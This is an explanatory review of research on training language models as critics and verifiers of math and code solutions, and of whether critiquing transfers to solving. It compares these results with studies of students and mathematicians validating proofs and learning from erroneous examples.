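In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on short critiques from the original critique fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%, probably because the model relies on long chains of thought and training on short texts taught it to shorten them.

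Training on longer critiques had the opposite effect. The researchers had the model critique its own solutions with a full chain of thought, then trained it on the critiques that led to the right answer. Its accuracy on the same problems rose to 60.2%.

Without a stronger teacher, this method can also be compared with self-distillation, in which a model trains on an equal number of its own correct solutions. The scores below are averages over four mathematics and science test sets.

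| Distilled model | Before this training | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

A stronger teacher can't explain the critiques' advantage of about one to three points, but the correct reasoning in them might. When the first solution was wrong, the researchers kept a critique only if it reached the right answer, so each of these critiques contains a successful second attempt at a problem the model had just failed. The critiques may therefore cover harder problems than the model's own correct solutions do.

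The researchers also had the 7B model critique and correct another model's solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Of the original solutions, 23.3% were right. The untrained model's corrections lowered this to 20.0%, while those it made after training on its own critiques raised it to 33.3%. The trained model therefore ended with four more correct solutions than the untrained one, but it solves about 60% of these problems when it works alone. It would have done much better to ignore the solutions, which fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that models do worse when given a wrong draft.

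### Rewarding right verdicts

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a teacher's text. In *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a programming problem with a candidate program and writes a critique. It gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the results of running the program on tests, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models trained, had no stronger model to learn from, because it already solves 43.7% of the problems and the model that wrote the candidate programs solves 32.2%.

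The researchers used critique for 20% of the training problems. On the other 80%, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for the share of tests they passed. The comparison model trained on the same problems but only wrote programs.

On four sets of logic puzzles and questions unrelated to programming, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.7% before training, 48.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.8% after training that included critique. Of the 6.1-point total gain, 4.0 points are beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved, a difference of 28 correct answers out of 720. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one trained model of each kind, and training them again could change it noticeably.

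On programming itself, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was 1.5 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. It depended on the share of critique in the training:

| Share of critique | Average programming score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

A model trained only to give verdicts was no better at programming than the untrained one. Ruan and colleagues suspect that such training pushes the model towards judging programs instead of writing them. Critique training helped only when it supplemented practice in solving. *V₁* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained both to write programs and to compare pairs of them wrote better programs on the first attempt than a model trained only to write them.

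As with critique fine-tuning, Critique-Coder's training improved its solving but did not produce useful self-critique. The 4B version wrote ten programs for each problem and critiqued each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most approvals did not improve its score. The researchers argue that the model has learned to critique its reasoning before it answers, not the finished program. Its longer chains of thought are consistent with this, but these could also improve its solving for other reasons.

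### Why helpful critics can still be poor judges

A good critic judges solutions correctly and helps the solver improve. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can improve one of these skills without the other. Its critic writes critiques for a separate solver, which revises its solution in response and stays fixed while the critic trains. The study therefore can't show whether the critic becomes a better solver, but it shows what a critic learns from different rewards.

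An obvious reward is whether the solver's revision is correct. The researchers tried this and two variants:

1. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. It earns the same reward minus 1 if the original answer was already right.
3. It earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards favor the same critiques, because the second only subtracts a fixed amount for each solution. With both, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. With the third, the critic became too aggressive, which helped the solver repair more wrong answers but also led it to spoil right ones. In every case, verdicts improved for either correct or incorrect solutions and got worse for the other kind.

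To see how this can happen, suppose 66% of a solver's answers are right. The solver keeps the answers the critic approves and revises those it objects to. Of the answers it revises, the solver corrects 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 40% of the right ones.

| Critic | Average reward, first rule | Average reward, third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Objects to everything | 0.50 | 0.18 |
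| Always gives the right verdict | 0.76 | 0.23 |

A critic that judged perfectly would earn the most under both rules. But learning to tell right answers from wrong ones is hard, and a critic can easily raise its reward by approving or objecting more often. The feedback is also unreliable, because in this example a critic that correctly objects to a wrong answer still earns nothing the 70% of the time that the solver fails to fix it.

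Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards it only for correct verdicts. The second rewards it for correct revisions, gives a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalizes it for moving too far from the first-stage model.

On MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B as both solver and critic, the results were:

| Training of the critic | Verdict accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
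|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Imitating critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Best method that rewards only revisions | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% |

A critic that rejected every solution would have a verdict accuracy of about 63%, and the critics without a verdict reward did only slightly better. Rewarding verdicts directly raised accuracy substantially, and skipping the first stage lowered it by only three points, so the reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. Much better verdicts led to only slightly better revisions, presumably because the solver still has to find the right answer.

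In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem when they trained models to respond to criticism of their own answers. Rewarding only the final answer improved the models only slightly, because that reward doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that was right all along.

### Training one ability and testing both

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. One version was rewarded for right answers. The other also produced answers, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether its answers were right.

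The researchers then tested both versions on solving and judging. The solving test used six sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. For the judging test, they had the models assess solutions written by a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts after solving training | Verdicts after judging training | Solving after solving training | Solving after judging training |
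|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge solutions improves solving, but not the reverse. The two smaller models fit this pattern. But in the 7B model, the largest in the study, solving training raised verdict accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from judging training. The asymmetry may therefore be limited to small models.

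The evidence for the other direction also has a gap, because the paper's main table leaves out the untrained models. Solving scores are about the same after either kind of training, but the table doesn't show how much either kind changed them. For the 1.5B model, another table gives scores on MATH problems based on the model's most common answer to each problem. These were 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving training and 55.2% after judging training. By this measure, judging training did as well as solving training partly because neither helped much. The paper reports that this model's accuracy on single attempts also improved, and that gain may have been larger.

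When the models were trained to judge, they appear to have seen the problem and the final answer, but not the reasoning. A critic that sees only "6 hours" for the cyclist can't look for a wrong step, so it has to work out the time itself. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore partly rewards solving, and some transfer to solving is to be expected. According to *S²R* (2025), models tended to check answers by re-solving the problem even when prompted not to.

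But if judging a solution mostly means solving the problem again, training the small models to solve problems should also have improved their verdicts. Perhaps they gave verdicts without really trying to solve the problem, as Zhou's critic may have done before it had to write down its own answer.

Some of the improvement in verdicts may also come from a change in how strictly the model judges. The 1.5B model began below 50%, and its training used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which discourages a preference for either verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that a better threshold alone can make a small model's verdicts much more accurate.

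Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts can also teach it a shortcut. *Heimdall* (2025) warns that if the training data contain only wrong solutions to hard problems and only right ones to easy problems, a critic may learn to judge the problem's difficulty instead of the solution. Chen and colleagues discarded problems that the model always got wrong but apparently kept those it always got right, so their critic could still have learned to approve solutions because the problem was easy.

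In another test, the researchers planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue from there. The 7B model trained to judge solutions reached the right answer much more often than the untrained version, while training to solve problems helped only slightly. This is better evidence that training a model to judge changes how it solves problems, because the model had to recover from an error in its own chain of thought.

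As in *Critique-Coder*, combining the two kinds of training worked best. Alternating between them raised the three models' solving scores to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training on solving alone. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) also trained the two abilities together and found that both improved, with judging improving faster.

Training a stronger model to critique solutions may do little to improve its problem solving. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B as a critic and then tested it as a solver. Its accuracy went from 77% to 78% on AIME 2024 and from 66% to 68% on AIME 2025, differences that the paper treats as no real change.

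Evidence on whether training models to solve problems makes them better critics is also mixed. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made Qwen models more useful as critics of other model families. However, the mathematics-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Math was a worse critic than the general model of the same size. Transfer between solving and critiquing isn't simply symmetric, but neither direction is reliably stronger. It depends on the model's size, what the critic sees and whether the training includes practice in the other task.

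### What transfer shows about shared representations

If practice in judging makes a model better at solving, one possible explanation is that both tasks use the same internal representation of the mathematics. For the cyclist's problem, this could be a representation of when it is valid to average two speeds. Training a critic to notice when a solution averages speeds incorrectly would strengthen that representation, and the solver would then avoid the same mistake.

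Transfer can also happen without any such representation. If the critic judges a solution by solving the problem again, critique training is simply practice in solving. The training may also encourage a general habit, such as reasoning for longer or checking each step, that helps with almost any problem.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the benefit comes from a representation of particular content, it should be greatest on problems with similar content. The study with 600 critiques found little sign of this. Wang, Nie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of single logic problems and tested it on three tasks. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, its score rose from 5.0% to 24.2% after training on a problem of the same kind, but it rose slightly more after training on a problem about causes (25.0%) or calculating times (28.3%). On the task about calculating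 times, the score rose most after training on a problem of the same kind, from 2.5% to 14.0%, compared with 9.0% and 2.5% after training on the other two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have been general, with a smaller part tied to the content.

A lack of transfer is just as ambiguous, and does not show that the two abilities rely on separate representations. A model trained only to give verdicts may have as much programming knowledge as before, or more, but be less likely to write complete programs. A model that improves at solving problems without giving better verdicts may detect errors but still have too high a threshold for reporting them.

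None of these training studies examined the models' activations, so they can't show which internal changes caused the transfer. But a training experiment could provide stronger evidence for a shared representation. Researchers could train a model to reject solutions that average speeds incorrectly, using critiques that never give the correct calculation. If the model then made this mistake less often in its own solutions, and improved much less on unrelated problems, neither practice in solving nor a general habit would easily explain the result.

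## Error detection and problem solving in human mathematics learners

People also misjudge solutions to problems they can solve, and sometimes correctly judge solutions they couldn't have found. Researchers in mathematics education have studied this mostly with proofs. They use *validation* to mean reading an argument to decide whether it proves its claim.

### Students who judge other students' proofs

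Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Four were majoring in mathematics and four in secondary mathematics education. The theorem was that if n² is divisible by 3, for a positive integer n, then n is too. The students first tried to prove it themselves, and two succeeded. They then judged four arguments that earlier students had written:

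- Argument (a) splits the numbers into odd and even ones, mixes up its symbols and ends with the equation n² = 9n².
- Argument (b) supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and shows that n² isn't a multiple of 3 in either case. This is a valid proof, though it could be clearer.
- Argument (c) writes n² as 3x, rewrites this as nn = 3x, and concludes without a reason that 3 divides n.
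- Argument (d) starts from a multiple n² but immediately sets n = 3m, which is what it should prove. Apart from a slip in notation, it proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too.

The table shows how many of the eight students gave the right verdict on first reading and how many did at the end of the interview.

| Argument | First verdict right | Final verdict right |
|---|---|---|
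| (a) Muddled cases | 4 | 5 |
| (b) Valid proof | 5 | 8 |
| (c) Missing reason | 4 | 6 |
| (d) Converse | 2 | 7 |
| All 32 verdicts | 15 | 26 |

Selden and Selden remark that the students' initial judgments were probably about as good as chance. That is slightly harsh, because nine of the 17 answers that weren't right were "unsure". Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 (65%) were right. But three of the four arguments are flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%.

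By the end, all eight students accepted the valid proof, and they accepted flawed arguments in only 6 of 24 cases. They had become better both at recognizing the valid proof and at rejecting flawed arguments. The interviewer, who also taught their course, never revealed which arguments were proofs but kept asking questions. One student at first called argument (d) a proof. After several questions, she asked the interviewer to wait, thought silently for 30 seconds, and said it wasn't one, which suggests that she had the knowledge she needed from the start.

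Only the two students who had proved the theorem recognized that argument (d) proves the converse. But seven students rejected the argument, so at least five did so without being able to prove the theorem. In this small group, being able to solve the problem was associated with explaining the error but not with judging the argument correctly.

Solving also misled one of the two. Her first attempt at a proof had been a false start, and she thought she saw the same misstep in argument (a). She concluded that the argument proved the converse, but its actual flaw is different. Similarly, mistakes in their own attempts at solving led the critics in *Variation in Verification* to reject correct solutions.

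Most of the students' objections concerned details. Five of the eight commented on faulty notation such as n² = 9n², but few asked whether an argument started from the right assumptions and reached the right conclusion. The students said they checked every step carefully, but in practice they relied heavily on whether an argument made sense to them. One student wrote that argument (d) was a proof and the easiest of the four to understand. It probably was the easiest, since most of its algebra is correct and the error is in what it assumes.

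### What mathematicians do differently

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. The participants read alone, and nobody questioned them as they read. One new argument derives the integral of 1/x from a limit, and the other tries to prove that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1.

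| Argument | Accepted by mathematicians (of 12) | Accepted by students (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Muddled cases | 0 | 9 |
| (b) Valid proof | 7 | 11 |
| (c) Missing reason | 5 | 4 |
| (d) Converse | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

Arguments (a) and (d) and the one about primes contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected them, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). The students accepted the valid proof only slightly more often (61%).

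The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments. Five rejected the valid proof, and one of the five complained that it had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Verdicts on argument (c) probably depend on whether a reader considers it common knowledge that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Weber (2008) had also given the four arguments to eight mathematicians, who all agreed on only two. In tests of models, expert verdicts are therefore good labels for outright errors but poor ones for gaps in an argument.

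Cameras under the screen recorded where the participants looked. Eyes move in quick jumps between *fixations*, short pauses during which people take in information. Longer fixations usually mean the reader finds what they are looking at harder to process.

| Measure | Students | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time spent on formulae | 55% | 45% |
| Average fixation on a formula | 0.43 s | 0.34 s |
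| Jumps between lines, per proof | 53 | 79 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time. They also spent about the same time on the formulae, roughly six minutes over the six arguments, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. This supports Selden and Selden's impression that students concentrate on surface features.

Most of the mathematicians' extra jumps were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for *warrants*, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. A reader has to decide whether a step needs a warrant, work out which one the writer had in mind, and judge whether it holds. In step 3 of the cyclist's solution, the unstated warrant is the false claim that a trip's average speed is the mean of the speeds on its parts.

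To test this idea, Inglis and Alcock counted how often people reading the argument about primes looked from one line back to the line before and then returned. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, while the students did it 5.0 more times. Because six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant, readers who look back more often in general would tend to show a larger difference. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the mathematicians' difference was three times the students', while they moved between lines only about 50% more often overall.

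Eye movements can't show whether a reader found the warrant or noticed that it was false. The warrant in this argument is that every number with remainder 1 after division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample because its only prime factor is 3, but a reader has to think of testing 9. Looking back may also be part of any careful reading. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found that eye movements hardly differed between reading to check a proof and reading to understand it.

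### Whether studying errors makes people better solvers

A *worked example* is a written-out solution for learners to study. An *erroneous example* is a worked example with a deliberate mistake, usually one that learners commonly make. For instance, a fictional pupil might claim that 0.35 is larger than 0.7 because 35 is larger than 7. Learners have to find, explain, or correct the mistake.

Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils learning about the size of decimals to compare either two correct examples or a correct example with an incorrect one. Pupils who saw incorrect examples learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more about correct concepts during the lesson, so discussing errors didn't just teach them wrong ideas. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson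 published this work as an article in 2012.

In algebra, the benefit of studying examples has appeared mainly in conceptual understanding. Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013), in *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, added examples to a computer tutor that teaches pupils to solve equations. In their first experiment, pupils who explained examples while practising understood the concepts better than those who only practised. The second experiment, with 64 eighth-graders, compared correct examples, incorrect examples and a mixture of both. Incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, seemed especially good for conceptual understanding. A pupil who understands why a step is wrong doesn't necessarily solve more equations, so this is only partial evidence that critiquing solutions helps pupils solve problems.

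In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014), 208 middle-school pupils either found, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors with decimals or solved equivalent problems with feedback. The pupils who had worked on errors did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether answers were correct. A larger experiment, *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, found no difference between the groups immediately after the lessons, but the error group did better a week later.

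The error group's advantage was 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in that group would have gained more than about 63% of the pupils who solved problems. The pupils who solved problems liked their lessons better, so enjoyment was a poor guide to how much pupils would remember.

In these two experiments, pupils in the error group also corrected the errors, which requires solving at least part of the problem. The benefit may therefore come from seeing or producing the right step next to the wrong one. The same may be true of critique fine-tuning, the closest counterpart for language models, because its critiques usually contain correct reasoning.

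### Prior knowledge and marked errors

A learner who can't find the error in an example may learn nothing from it, or may learn the error. Große and Renkl tested this in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), using probability examples. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped learners with more prior knowledge solve unfamiliar problems. Learners who knew little did better with only correct solutions, though marking the errors helped them with incorrect ones. The more knowledgeable learners didn't need the marking, presumably because they could find the errors themselves.

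Other results don't fit this pattern. SERP Institute's *MathByExample*, a page by a developer of classroom materials, reports that exercises with correct and incorrect algebra examples helped pupils with little prior knowledge the most. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, the decimal lessons that Adams and colleagues tested worked for pupils at different levels of ability. These lessons guided pupils through finding and fixing each error and told them whether they were right, which is more support than a flawed solution alone gives. Low prior knowledge may matter less when a lesson helps pupils find the errors.

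In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 42 papers and found that erroneous examples helped learners slightly more, on average, than correct examples or problem solving. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations, which would put the average learner in the error group ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. The benefit was larger when learners had to explain the error or received an explanation.

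*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) covered 55 studies of all kinds of worked examples. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, and it was larger for correct examples alone than for incorrect examples or a mix of the two. Effects were smaller in studies that asked learners to explain the examples, the opposite of what Alemdag and colleagues found for errors.

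Explanations may be more useful for errors than for correct solutions. Learners can see what to do from a correct example without an explanation, but an unexplained error leaves them with a wrong procedure. The conflict could also come from differences between the studies. Experiments with incorrect examples often ask for explanations, as Booth and colleagues did, so comparing studies can't easily separate the effect of the incorrect examples from that of the explanations. Neither meta-analysis supports replacing correct solutions with flawed ones.

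### Doing a task and monitoring it

Psychologists distinguish between doing a task and keeping track of how it is going. Nelson and Narens set out an influential version of this distinction in *Metamemory* (1990), a theory of how people judge their own learning. In their theory, the *object level* carries out the task, and the *meta level* holds a picture of how the task is going. *Monitoring* passes information from the object level to the meta level, and *control* sends instructions back, such as to continue, stop or try something else.

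Suppose someone answers the cyclist's problem by averaging the two speeds and writes down 12.5 km/h. Feeling unsure about that step is monitoring, and going back to divide the distance by the time is control. The mistake can remain uncorrected because they never doubt the step, ignore their doubt, or respond to it by changing something else.

When a person judges someone else's solution, judging becomes the object-level task, and monitoring means tracking how reliable that judgment is. Noticing one's own mistakes and finding someone else's are therefore different tasks, even if both depend on the same mathematics. Tsui separates the same two tasks in language models in the "blind spot" experiment.

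The undergraduates had trouble both judging proofs and monitoring their own understanding. They took the feeling that they understood an argument as a sign that it was correct. Selden and Selden suspect that this feeling is more trustworthy in mathematicians, whose sense of understanding includes correctness, and that people improve it by checking many arguments.

Experts can also be wrong about how they work. Some of the mathematicians in Weber's study said that they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. But the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she scans proofs first, but her eye movements showed that she had not. The proofs were short, so mathematicians may still skim longer ones.

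Studying errors may help pupils monitor their own performance. According to The Learning Scientists, pupils who had studied erroneous examples judged how well they did on later tests more accurately than those who had solved problems.

A language model's confidence rating is comparable to a report from the meta level, and its decision to retry is comparable to control. A probe's reading is comparable to neither, because researchers take it from outside the model and the model may never use the information.

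### What a teacher needs besides the mathematics

Inglis and Alcock cite studies in which primary and secondary teachers accepted invalid arguments as proofs, even though judging solutions is part of their job. Weber draws a similar conclusion from earlier research on mathematics majors and teachers.

Diagnosing an error takes more than rejecting a wrong answer. Suppose a pupil writes 302 − 158 = 256. Anyone who can subtract will get 144 and see that the pupil is wrong. To help, a teacher has to realize that the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger in every column: 3 − 1, 5 − 0 and 8 − 2. The teacher can test this diagnosis by setting 431 − 178, for which the same rule would give 347 instead of 253.

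Ball, Thames and Phelps, in *Content Knowledge for Teaching* (2008), call such knowledge *specialized content knowledge*, which is mathematical knowledge that people who use mathematics in other jobs seldom need. A teacher must be able to subtract to recognize the pupil's rule, but that isn't enough, because subtracting correctly never requires working out how a wrong procedure produces its answers. Language models showed a similar gap in MalruleLib, where they had to predict a pupil's wrong answers.

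However, someone can know enough mathematics to check a solution without being able to solve the problem unaided. Every student in Selden and Selden's study eventually recognized the valid proof, though only two had been able to write one. Selden and Selden point out that constructing a proof usually requires more ideas to come to mind at the right time than validating one does. A validator may still have to supply missing reasons and prove small claims, but can see from the argument where they are needed.

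### How far the comparison with models goes

People and models are most comparable when both judge a written proof without a reference solution. The first-year students accepted 52% of the clearly flawed arguments, a rate between those of Claude Sonnet 4 (41%) and GPT-4.1 (80%) in *Hard2Verify*. But the students read short undergraduate arguments, while the models judged long solutions to olympiad problems and had to label every step, so these figures can't be used to rank people against models.

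Human readers and models also differ in what determines their effort. A reader decides how long to spend on a proof, and one of the undergraduates studied argument (a) for 15 minutes before wrongly accepting it. Interview questions also prompted students to keep thinking when they might have stopped. A model's prompt, its training and any output limit determine how much reasoning it writes. A model that gives a one-word verdict is therefore not closely comparable to a student with unlimited time, and these studies have no real equivalent to a model checking one proof 64 separate times.

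People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they look back at earlier lines, and they can reread line 1 with line 5 in mind. A language model has the whole solution in its context, but its activations for line 1 can't change in response to line 5. It can do something like rereading only by writing about line 1 again or receiving the text a second time. Mathematicians' habit of frequently looking back is therefore not equivalent to attention between lines in a network, although both use earlier information in a later step.

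The pupils who worked with decimals still showed what they had learned on a test a week later. But when a model reads a flawed example in its prompt, its weights stay the same, so nothing carries over to a new conversation unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. Therefore, only studies that train models on critiques are comparable to the classroom experiments.

Students and language models both see many finished solutions. Selden and Selden note that students reasonably assume textbook proofs are correct and have little practice judging whether a proof is valid. Models learn from an enormous number of finished texts, which often leave out the failed attempts and corrections that came before. Reinforcement learning gives reasoning models practice with their own attempts, as homework does for students, but neither necessarily involves judging someone else's argument.

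Even exercises that ask students to find an error may prepare them poorly for checking real arguments. Selden and Selden found that most flawed proofs in textbooks contain a single, deliberate mistake. They recommend that students also discuss real arguments by other students, which can contain several mistakes, some of which don't affect whether the argument proves the theorem.
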